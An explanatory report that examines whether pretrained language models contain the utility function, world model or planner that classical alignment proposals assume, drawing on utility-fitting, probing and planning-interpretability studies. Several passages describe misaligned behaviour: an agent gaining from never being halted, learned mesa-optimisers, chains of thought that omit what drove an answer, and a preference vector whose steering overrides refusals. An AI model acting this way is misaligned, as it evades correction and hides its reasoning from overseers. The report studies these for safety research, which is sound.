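# Alignment proposals that presuppose an explicit utility function or an inspectable world model

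## What parts do these proposals assume an AI system has?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of its best-known theory predates large language models and assumes a program that keeps a stated objective and a model of the world in separate components, and plans by consulting both. Several safety proposals modify or use one of these components. One rewrites the objective so that the program has nothing to gain or lose when people switch it off. Another subtracts a penalty for side effects from the objective, and a third uses the world model to prove that a plan is harmless before the program carries it out.

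Developers build today's leading AI systems by training one large neural network to predict text or other data, then training it further to behave as an assistant. They don't write an objective into a specific part of the network or install a separate world model. The older proposals therefore still apply only if such a network contains the parts they require, or if someone can add them.

### The classical agent

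The textbook agent has a world model, a utility function and a planner. The world model is whatever answers the question of what would happen if the agent took a given action, usually with probabilities attached. The utility function gives a number to each outcome, or to a whole history of events. The planner compares the possible actions and picks the one with the highest expected score:

a* = argmax over a of E[U | a], where E[U | a] = Σ P(h | a) · U(h), summed over histories h

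P(h | a) is the probability that the world model gives to history h if the agent takes action a, and U(h) is that history's utility.

This report's running example is an agent that tidies a company's shared files and that an operator can halt at any moment. The agent finds a folder of apparent duplicates, which it can delete, move to an archive or leave alone. Its utility function assigns 10 to a tidy drive with nothing lost, 8 to a drive with the folder archived, 0 to an untouched drive and −40 to a drive that has lost a file somebody needed (the numbers are invented). If the world model puts the chance of such a loss from deleting at 10%, deleting scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 and archiving scores 8, so the planner archives. If the chance is 1%, deleting scores 9.5 and the planner deletes. The choice flips at 4%, so a world model that cannot distinguish a 2% risk from a 6% risk is too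 coarse for this decision. The choice also depends on the utility function. If its author forgot about lost files and scored them at 0, deleting would score 9 and the planner would delete even at the 10% risk. And because a halt leaves the drive untouched, at utility 0, the agent's expected utility is higher if the operator never halts it.

The purest version of this design is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal that maximises expected value exactly and that no computer can run. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives the general form. At each time step the agent sends an action and receives an observation. A utility function maps every finite history of actions and observations to a number between 0 and 1. The value of a history is its own discounted utility plus the expected value of the best way to continue it. AIXI's world model is a weighted mixture of all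 programs that could be producing the observations. Each program q has weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI's utility comes from a reward in the observations.

AIXI is also separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic", meaning that they exchange signals with the environment through fixed channels and are made of different stuff from it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the assumption more precisely as the condition that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy, which is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. The file agent breaks that assumption because its program sits on a company server, the halt command runs on the same network, and its own configuration file may be in one of the folders it is tidying.

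Utility is easy to confuse with reward and value. A reward function scores single steps, during training or planning; for the file agent, it might give one point per duplicate removed. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines it as a function of the history so far, the action and the next observation. The sum of rewards is the return, and the value of a policy is the expected return from following it. A value function is a learned estimate of future reward from a given state, or from an action in that state, in which case it is written Q. For a half-sorted folder, it might predict forty more points. If an operator edits the reward function after training, the learned value estimates stay the same, and an agent that acts on those estimates behaves as before until somebody retrains it.

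Not every goal can be expressed as a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions on histories, and derives the conditions the ordering must meet for a single scalar reward to express it. An absolute rule, such as never risking a legal record for any gain in tidiness, is a standard example of an ordering that expected reward cannot reproduce.

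The phrase "the agent's utility function" has a more basic ambiguity, because it can mean either a measure of the agent's behaviour or a component inside the agent. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian define utility on histories of world states and treat it as part of the designer's problem, outside the agent. They write that some agents may contain an explicit copy, but "this is by no means required". One can therefore rate the file agent by a utility function, and even find that it behaves nearly optimally by that measure, although it contains no utility function to inspect and edit. Most of the proposals covered here need the agent to contain an explicit copy, which is a stronger assumption than needing only a measure of its behaviour.

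### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, then working with the alignment company Conjecture, gave this difference its most widely used name in a 2022 essay. Direct optimisation is a search for the best action at the moment of decision. Chess programs that build a tree of possible moves for each position do this, and so does AIXI. Amortised optimisation does the work beforehand: a system learns from many past cases a mapping that gives an answer without a fresh search. Readers of the essay found mistakes in its formulas. An early version maximised a loss that it should have minimised, and the formula for the direct case compared a distribution over parameters with a joint distribution over parameters and data. The idea survives the correction. Direct optimisation is the formula for a* above, solved anew for every decision. Amortised optimisation fits parameters φ once, by minimising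 average loss over a dataset of N situations x and good answers y:

φ* = argmin over φ of (1/N) Σ L(y_i, f_φ(x_i)), summed over i = 1 to N

When a new situation x arrives, the system outputs f_φ*(x). Utility appears nowhere in that last step.

The vocabulary predates the essay. "Amortise" comes from statistics, where it means spreading computation over many problems, and *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) had already sorted reinforcement-learning algorithms along these lines. Amos's textbook treatment, *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), gives the most precise definition. A model is fully amortised if it maps a situation to a solution without accessing the objective, and semi-amortised if it still uses the objective, typically over several rounds of improvement. Amortisation is attractive because it is fast. In one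 of Amos's examples, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. However, Millidge's *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that amortised estimates are generally less accurate than those from a fresh search.

A reader of Millidge's essay gave an example that shows why this matters for safety. Suppose a developer has a reward model, a separate network trained to predict how humans would rate a chatbot's answers. The developer can have the chatbot write a hundred answers to every question and send the one the reward model rates highest. Or the developer can use the ratings to train the chatbot until its first answer tends to rate well. The two systems may behave much alike. But if somebody corrects an error in the reward model, the first system's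 answers change the same day, while the second system's answers don't change until its next round of training.

An agent can have a separate world model and reward predictor without using them to plan when it acts. One example is DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats as the state of the art among systems that learn a world model. As described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it has a world model with an output that predicts reward, a "critic" that estimates future return and an "actor" that chooses actions. These parts resemble those of the classical agent, but Kevin Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the planning happens in the background. The world model generates imaginary sequences of events, which are used to train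 the actor. After training, the actor maps the current state directly to an action, so removing the reward predictor would not change the agent's behaviour.

Millidge argued that, given enough computing power, a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, so designers can control it only through its objective. An amortised system stays closer to its training data, so designers can also control it through their choice of data, and he thought such systems were likely to be much safer overall. He expected capable AI to combine the two approaches. In the Go program AlphaGo, learned networks suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a tree search uses their output to choose a move. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (2020) similarly combines a learned policy with planning. Millidge guessed that advanced AI would be a hybrid that runs mostly on amortised computation,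 though he called himself highly uncertain. By early 2025, in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), he wrote that online reinforcement learning had begun to create such hybrids, and that purely amortised pretrained models had been the easy case for alignment.

Critics disputed the inference from how a network learned to how it works. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser. A commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a later summary of the essay, observed that a direct optimiser sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser. The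 definitions are nearly the same, and a mesa-optimiser is best understood as a direct optimiser that nobody designed. If searching is the best way to produce the right answers, fitting φ may yield a network that searches.

Millidge had granted the possibility in a postscript, but he thought it hard to realise in current networks because one pass through a network has a fixed length and no loop in which to grow a search tree. This argument is weaker than it looks because a language model reads its own earlier output before producing the next word, which gives it a loop, as he acknowledged and several readers stressed. Others doubted that anyone knows what architecture a search requires. However, behaviour that looks purposeful does not prove that a network is searching, since the network can pick up habits that merely worked in training. The distinction is therefore reliable for parts that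 engineers build, where one can read the code and see which parts consult which. For parts that a network learns, experiments on trained networks have to determine which side of the distinction they fall on.

### How a pretrained model comes about

A pretrained generative model begins as a network with random weights. For text, the training program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection. The network assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After many repetitions, the network predicts well. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning. In this last stage, a reward model or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs or a sum is right) scores the network's attempts, and further small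 adjustments make high-scoring attempts more likely.

In both stages, the objective belongs to the training program. The prediction loss and the reward model act on the network from outside, leaving a set of changed weights. To predict a report of what happened after somebody deleted a folder, a network may well have to learn a good deal about folders and deletion. But training doesn't require it to keep this knowledge in one place, or separate from its knowledge of grammar and of what people tend to say. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Iterative Amortized Inference* about how language models adapt to a new task from examples in the prompt. One trained network both adapts and predicts, and it is "non-trivial to pinpoint" which activations serve which purpose. In their formal account, the split is partly a matter of convention, because any computation in the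 adaptation step could be moved into the prediction step.

### Four questions and four routes

Proposals as different as a shutdown scheme and a formal proof of safety are hard to compare in their authors' own terms, so this report applies the same four questions to each. These questions are original to this report.

A proposal may need a utility function, a world model, a planner or some combination of them, and it may require somebody to query, read, edit or replace those parts. Querying a part means giving it an input and using the output, as when a penalty for side effects uses the file agent's world model to predict how many files will remain. Reading a part means checking what it represents, which requires it to be inspectable, that is, open to examination by people or tools. Editing a part means changing it while leaving the rest of the system alone, and replacing it means putting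 another in its place. These demands differ greatly in difficulty. Anyone who can type a question can query a language model about lost files, but they may not be able to find and alter what the model represents about them.

The third question is whether the part must govern behaviour. For some purposes, a world model only needs to inform a human reviewer. But a proposal that works by changing the agent's motives must change the utility function that drives the agent's actions, and a corrected copy elsewhere in the system is useless. A part is fully separable if one can locate it, one can change it without changing the rest, and it governs behaviour. DreamerV3's reward predictor meets the first two conditions but does not govern behaviour once training is over.

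Finally, the proposals differ in how exact the part must be. To choose correctly between deleting and archiving, the file agent only needed a world model that put the risk on the correct side of 4%. Other proposals depend on two expected utilities being equal, or on a bound that holds in every case, so a small error can make the whole proposal fail.

If a pretrained model does not come with the part, there are four routes by which somebody might supply it:

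- extracting it from the weights, for instance by finding the internal activity that tracks whether a file is still in use and learning to read or alter it;
- prompting the model to play the part, by asking it what would happen if the agent deleted the folder, or how bad that would be;
- training an added part on top, such as a reward model or a small network that takes the large one's activations and predicts the loss of a file;
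- having the model write the part out as a separate program, for instance a simulator of the shared drive that engineers can read and test line by line.

The four routes fail in different ways. A part extracted from the weights may reflect the model's decisions without causing them. A prompted answer can change with the wording of the question, and may not match whatever produces the model's actions when it works on the drive. An added part has only as much influence as the surrounding system gives it. The reward model, for example, ranks a hundred answers in one design but goes unused in the other. The written program is the easiest of the four to inspect, but it can still be wrong about the company's files. If the network that wrote the program also chooses the actions, the program doesn't constrain them unless someone makes them depend on it.

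## Does a pretrained model contain a utility function or a planner?

A large language model (LLM) is trained to find the most likely next word. Participants in the online discussion *Does a LLM have a utility function?* argued that this goal describes the training signal, which no longer acts on the network once training ends. They were responding to the common first answer that the goal is obviously the model's utility function. One participant added that nobody can make an AI safe by changing its utility function unless that function is a distinct component of the system. A pretrained model could have such a component only if it learned one during training.

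Researchers who look for a utility function in a pretrained model make claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a utility function fits the model's choices. A stronger claim is that the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs, encode such a function. The strongest is that the function drives the model's behavior, which is the claim that matters to anyone who wants to edit the model's motives.

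Suppose a language model runs the file agent. An observer who logs its decisions may find that a score for each state of the drive predicts them well. This alone means little, because any behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. A fit becomes informative when a few numbers predict many choices that the observer did not use to find those numbers.

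### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to say which state it would prefer, replying only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times to estimate the probability that the model would choose one state over the other.

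They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If archiving a folder has mean utility 1, deleting it has mean utility 0 and each has variance 0.5, the formula predicts that the model picks archiving 84% of the time. Fitting means finding the means and variances that best match the recorded choices.

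The fit improved steadily with the models' general ability. Larger models gave firmer answers and produced fewer cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. The probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible prizes, as the classical agent's formula requires. Some of the fitted values were disturbing, and GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

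Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced this ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, then on a five-point scale that included one. On the four-point scale, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues also put 180 survey questions to five leading models, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries.

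Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some effects of this sort. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the question inside long software logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. They had also noticed that models sometimes answer "A" regardless of the order of the options. They interpreted this as expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 split. But all of these checks kept the forced choice, which Khan and colleagues changed.

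The two results are compatible. A slight preference can decide a forced choice but disappear when the model is allowed to decline, and training as an assistant could easily teach a model to say that all lives are equal. Neither questionnaire establishes which answer would guide the model's actions if lives were at stake. The fitted utility function depends on how the model is questioned, whereas anyone trying to edit the model's motives needs something that persists outside the questionnaire.

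### Do the fitted preferences predict actions?

Several 2026 studies measured behaviour instead of questionnaire answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models from ten providers to carry out the tasks they chose. The models still had preferences, which were similar across models. So at least some preferences remain when a choice has consequences, although choosing between two tasks is still close to answering the original questionnaire.

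Other comparisons found that models' choices differ from what their answers suggest. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), most models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but favoured the algorithms when they had to choose which to rely on. The median model was 2.62 times as likely to favour the human in its ratings as in its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict play in the final round of economic games, where there is no later round to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would win for itself.

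The sharpest test comes from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. An agent that maximises utility should work harder when success brings about something it values. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as competitions. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won, and varied only whether that outcome ranked high or low in the model's own utilities. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

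The judges preferred the entry with the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, since simply urging them to perform well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They also didn't simply ignore sponsors. When the promised outcome was harmful, their entries beat those from a prompt with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. But the researchers had picked causes that the models' developers had probably trained them to avoid, so this effect may be a learned reaction to harmful requests that doesn't involve weighing outcomes.

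Other evidence suggests that preferences do affect some behaviour, especially when the model is deciding what to recommend or whether to continue. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a multi-step agentic task depends on who will receive the resulting donation. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusals, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. These preferences do not behave like the single U in the classical formula, which would affect every action that changes the probability of a valued outcome.

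### Preferences inside the network

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, small models that take a weighted sum of a network's activations, to predict each outcome's fitted utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This supports the claim that the activations encode the utilities, but a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Showing that the network uses the encoded utilities requires changing them and observing a change in its behaviour.

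In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the model's activations. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, which they call the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, better than a probe trained on a separate network that encodes only the content of the text.

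They then added the vector to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99% depending on the sign, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. So something in Gemma's activations both encodes preferences between tasks and controls the choice. This is the best evidence in the literature covered here for an internal part that resembles a utility function.

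The vector differs from a utility function in ways that matter for alignment proposals. Prompting Gemma to play an evil character reversed the vector's ranking of harmful and harmless tasks, so what it encodes depends on the character the model is playing. Intervening on the vector also overrode the model's refusals of harmful requests, so changing it also affects other behavior. Directions orthogonal to it also predicted preferences, so editing one might leave the others in place. The same methods produced no comparable steering effect in Qwen, the larger model. The vector rates tasks described in the prompt, whereas U(h) rates the histories that an action would bring about.

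Mazeika and colleagues instead tried to change a model's utilities by training it. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model vote in the role of people drawn from US census data, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer the paired questions as the assembly did. On questions outside the training set, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This method does not require finding the utility function, because it adjusts weights throughout the network until the answers change. But nobody knows whether the training changed the model's motives or only how it answers such questions.

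The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and counted how often it named the option with its highest fitted utility. The largest models in the study did so more than 60% of the time. The Llama model did so 36.6% of the time before the researchers rewrote its utilities and 30.0% afterward. So even in conversation, this small model usually named an option other than the one with the highest fitted utility, and rewriting its utilities gives correspondingly weak control over what it does.

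### The implicit reward of a tuned model

Models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) seem to have an exact formula for their reward. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a method for training a model on pairs of answers that people have compared. The subtitle of their paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

The derivation starts from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer has a reference model π_ref and a reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to prompt x, and wants a new policy π that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference:

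maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the price of moving away. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

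r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so DPO does not train a separate reward model. It writes the reward as the scaled log-ratio and trains the policy to make it higher for the answers people preferred.

Suppose the reference version of the file agent archives a folder of duplicates with probability 10% and deletes it with probability 50%, and the tuned version archives with probability 40% and deletes with probability 20%. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14 for archiving and 0.1 × log 0.4 = −0.09 for deleting, apart from the shared term. These numbers correctly describe how tuning changed the agent. However, an observer calculates them afterwards from the agent's choice probabilities, and the agent did not look them up in order to choose.

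For this reason, nobody can edit the implicit reward and let the policy respond. With the reference model and β fixed, raising the reward for archiving relative to deleting requires making archiving relatively more likely, which means changing the policy directly. By contrast, a developer can correct a separate reward model without changing the policy. The formula also yields a "reward" for any pair of models that give every answer a positive probability, even if one of them was tuned to write like a pirate. The implicit reward can still rank answers or help an auditor see what tuning encouraged, so it may serve a proposal that only needs to query a reward, but it cannot serve one that changes motives.

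### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal or nearly so. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz and colleagues applied it to language models. They compared the outputs of models tuned to be less toxic with those of untuned versions, and extracted reward models that predicted human preferences with up to 80.4% accuracy. Tuning new models on the extracted rewards gave comparable or better results on toxicity tests. The method therefore recovered something useful about the goal of the training, but this does not show that the extracted reward model is a part of the network.

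A related method separates beliefs from preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model to estimate the probabilities of the possible facts and say what it would decide, then fit the cost function that best rationalises its decisions. For the file agent, one would ask for the probability that somebody needs the folder and record whether the agent deletes it. If it deletes at a stated risk of 3% but archives at 5%, its implied cost of losing a file is close to the −40 of the original example. If the model decides using different probabilities from the ones it states, that mismatch will distort the fitted cost.

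Behaviour does not determine a unique reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. In a 2018 paper on inferring the preferences of irrational agents, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the same policy can come from a competent planner with reward R or a perfectly incompetent planner with reward −R, and that a preference for simple explanations does not settle which. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming how the agent plans. That assumption is doubtful for a pretrained model, so researchers have looked for planning directly.

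### Planning inside networks

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reported an early causal result from the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which suggests a move in one pass without the tree search that normally accompanies it. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Altering the activations on the squares of future moves damaged the network's choice of its present move far more than altering those on most other squares. This weakens Millidge's argument that a single pass leaves little room for search, although looking ahead along one line involves less search than comparing many.

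Bush and colleagues found a fuller planner in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is recurrent, so it runs the same layers repeatedly before each move, and its designers gave it no world model or search procedure. Probes showed that its activations encoded predictions, for each square, of the direction from which the agent would step onto it and the direction in which the agent would push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan that the network extended and revised over successive repetitions. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent followed it. The agent also solved more puzzles when given extra repetitions before moving, as one would expect of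 a system that searches.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the mechanism further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Some activations act like value estimates because their strength determines which branch of a plan survives. But the network handles each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan and these values. An engineer looking for a single world model, utility function and planner would find their roles spread across the network.

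These are small networks trained by reinforcement learning on a single game. For language models, the best-known case is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features in its activations represented candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted a "green" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "green". The early activity therefore influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

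This shows that the model chose a target in advance and worked toward it, but not that it predicted several finished lines and scored them, as a classical planner would. The ability varies between models. Nainani and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), set causal criteria for planning and applied them to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Gemma improvised its rhymes without fixing a target word in advance. On programming tasks, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one word fragment to the next.

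Developers train reasoning models to write out long solutions before answering, and research suggests that this training partly reuses what the model learned in pretraining. Ward and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that is linked to backtracking, which means abandoning a line of thought and trying another. Adding this direction to the activations of a reasoning model derived from the same base made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect. Reasoning training had apparently connected an existing representation to a new behaviour, and the resulting search takes place largely in the text the model writes.

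### Plans written in words

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. It gives a language model the loop that a single pass lacks, and it often looks like planning. The file agent might write that deleting the folder would save space, but that the finance team opened one of the files last week, so archiving is better. This text contains possible actions, their predicted outcomes and a choice between them, and anybody can read it.

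A reasoning model's written plan can also affect its final answer. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues took reasoning models' solutions to mathematics problems and had the models continue many times from each sentence, using either the original sentence or a replacement with a different meaning. They judged a sentence's influence by how much the final answers changed. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had an unusually large influence. An engineer can therefore intervene on a written plan by changing a sentence, at least in problems of this kind.

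But the chain of thought may leave out considerations that affected the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by placing hints in the prompts of test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A model that can answer an easy question in a single pass doesn't need written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that the written reasoning is more trustworthy when the task is too hard to complete without it, because the model then has to do at least part of its reasoning in writing.

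The chain of thought gives a proposal that needs a planner something people can find, read and edit, and that governs behaviour to some degree. But it is not a separable planner, because the same network writes the plan, evaluates it and carries it out. If an operator deletes the file agent's sentence about saving space, the preference may remain in the weights and reappear in the next sentence, or affect the action without appearing in the text.

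### Retargeting the search

If a network did contain a planner with a replaceable goal, alignment might become much simpler. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out this idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "just retarget the search". He assumed that a capable AI would develop a general-purpose search process and have an internal concept close to what its designers want, such as human values or the user's intent. Designers with good enough tools would find both and make the search look for plans that satisfy the concept. They would not need to write down a utility function, since the AI's own concept would supply it.

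Wentworth expected a search with a replaceable goal because solving a hard problem means solving many smaller ones on the way. An agent that wants a tidy drive, for example, must find the owner of a folder and then free some space in the archive. A separate search for every possible subgoal would be wasteful, so training should favour one process that takes a description of a goal and returns a plan. Designers could then set the goal by changing the description that the process receives.

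For this to work, researchers would have to find a search that handles many kinds of goal and takes each goal from an identifiable place. The intended concept would have to exist in a form the search can use, and it would have to stay accurate when the search optimises for it. A rough concept of "a tidy drive" may classify ordinary folders well enough but still rate an empty drive as the tidiest. The search would also have to control the model's actions, because any actions produced by learned habits instead would still serve their old purpose.

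The Sokoban network meets part of this description. A search controls its moves, but researchers steered it by writing in a new route, and the goal of putting boxes on targets appears to be built into how the search works. Mini and colleagues came closer to changing a goal in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Their network moved a mouse through mazes toward cheese, and they found eleven channels in its activations that tracked the cheese's location. By altering these channels, they could sometimes send the mouse toward other places. Their control was partial because the network stored the goal redundantly and pursued different goals in different situations.

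In language models, the clearest candidate for a goal slot is the prompt, which lies outside the weights. An operator can change the file agent's target by first telling it to free space and later telling it to preserve records, and the agent will probably plan accordingly. Zhou and Ackerman's results are consistent with this, since a direct instruction improved the models' work where an outcome they supposedly valued did not. However, the agent still interprets the instruction with dispositions it learned in training, which a new prompt does not change. Retargeting in Wentworth's sense would require access to whatever turns the instruction into a standard for comparing plans, and the experiments on language models described here have not located it.

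## Does a pretrained model contain a usable world model?

A pretrained model is more likely to contain a world model than a utility function. It is trained to predict text, and much text describes what happened after somebody did something. Whether the resulting knowledge is usable depends on the proposal, and proposals require four different things of it.

Three of these correspond to querying, reading and editing: correct predictions on request, an internal state that people can read, and the ability to edit that state with the expected effect on behaviour. The fourth is correct answers about interventions, meaning what would happen if the agent itself took an action, regardless of why people usually take it. Any system that compares possible actions needs such answers.

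The last requirement demands more than accurate prediction. Suppose that employees delete a folder only after checking with its owner, and that 1% of these deletions lose a file somebody needs. A model trained on the company's logs would correctly predict a 1% risk of loss from a deletion. But the agent doesn't check with owners, and the risk for unchecked folders is 10%. With the utilities used earlier, the agent should delete at a 1% risk and archive at 10%, so a model that predicts the logs perfectly would lead it to delete when it should archive.

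### Reading and editing the state of a game

The classic experiment on reading and editing uses Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT network on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, with no board or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. A second network, trained with all games from one of the four possible opening moves left out, predicted an illegal move 0.02% of the time, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

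The researchers then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, which was only slightly better than they did on a network with random weights. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on the random network. The network had therefore learned to encode the board state in its activations, in a form that a small nonlinear classifier could read.

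To find out whether the network used this board, they edited it. They picked a square and adjusted the activations x step by step until the probe reported the altered board B′:

x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures its distance from B′ and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit in every later layer, because those layers otherwise drew on unedited information and partly undid the change. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, which suggests that the network derives its moves from the stored board.

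*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that the network represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Linear probes work with those labels, and simple vector addition is enough to edit the represented board. The first linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. An auditor who probes for the wrong categories can likewise conclude that a representation is missing when it isn't. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

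Othello is an unusually easy case because a short program can compute the true board, which gives the right answers for training a probe. Nobody has such a program for everything that matters about a company's files. A world model in the sense used here must also predict how an action changes the state, and a probe for the current board position does not test that.

### Reading a language model

A language model can represent far more than anyone could probe for item by item. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use the model's own vocabulary as the list of things to look for. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same word and at later ones. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts gives one matrix J for each layer, and the lens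 turns an activation vector h into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J h) )

W is the matrix the model normally uses to convert its final activations into word scores. The highest-scoring words name concepts that the activations generally make the model more likely to mention, even if it doesn't mention them in the current context.

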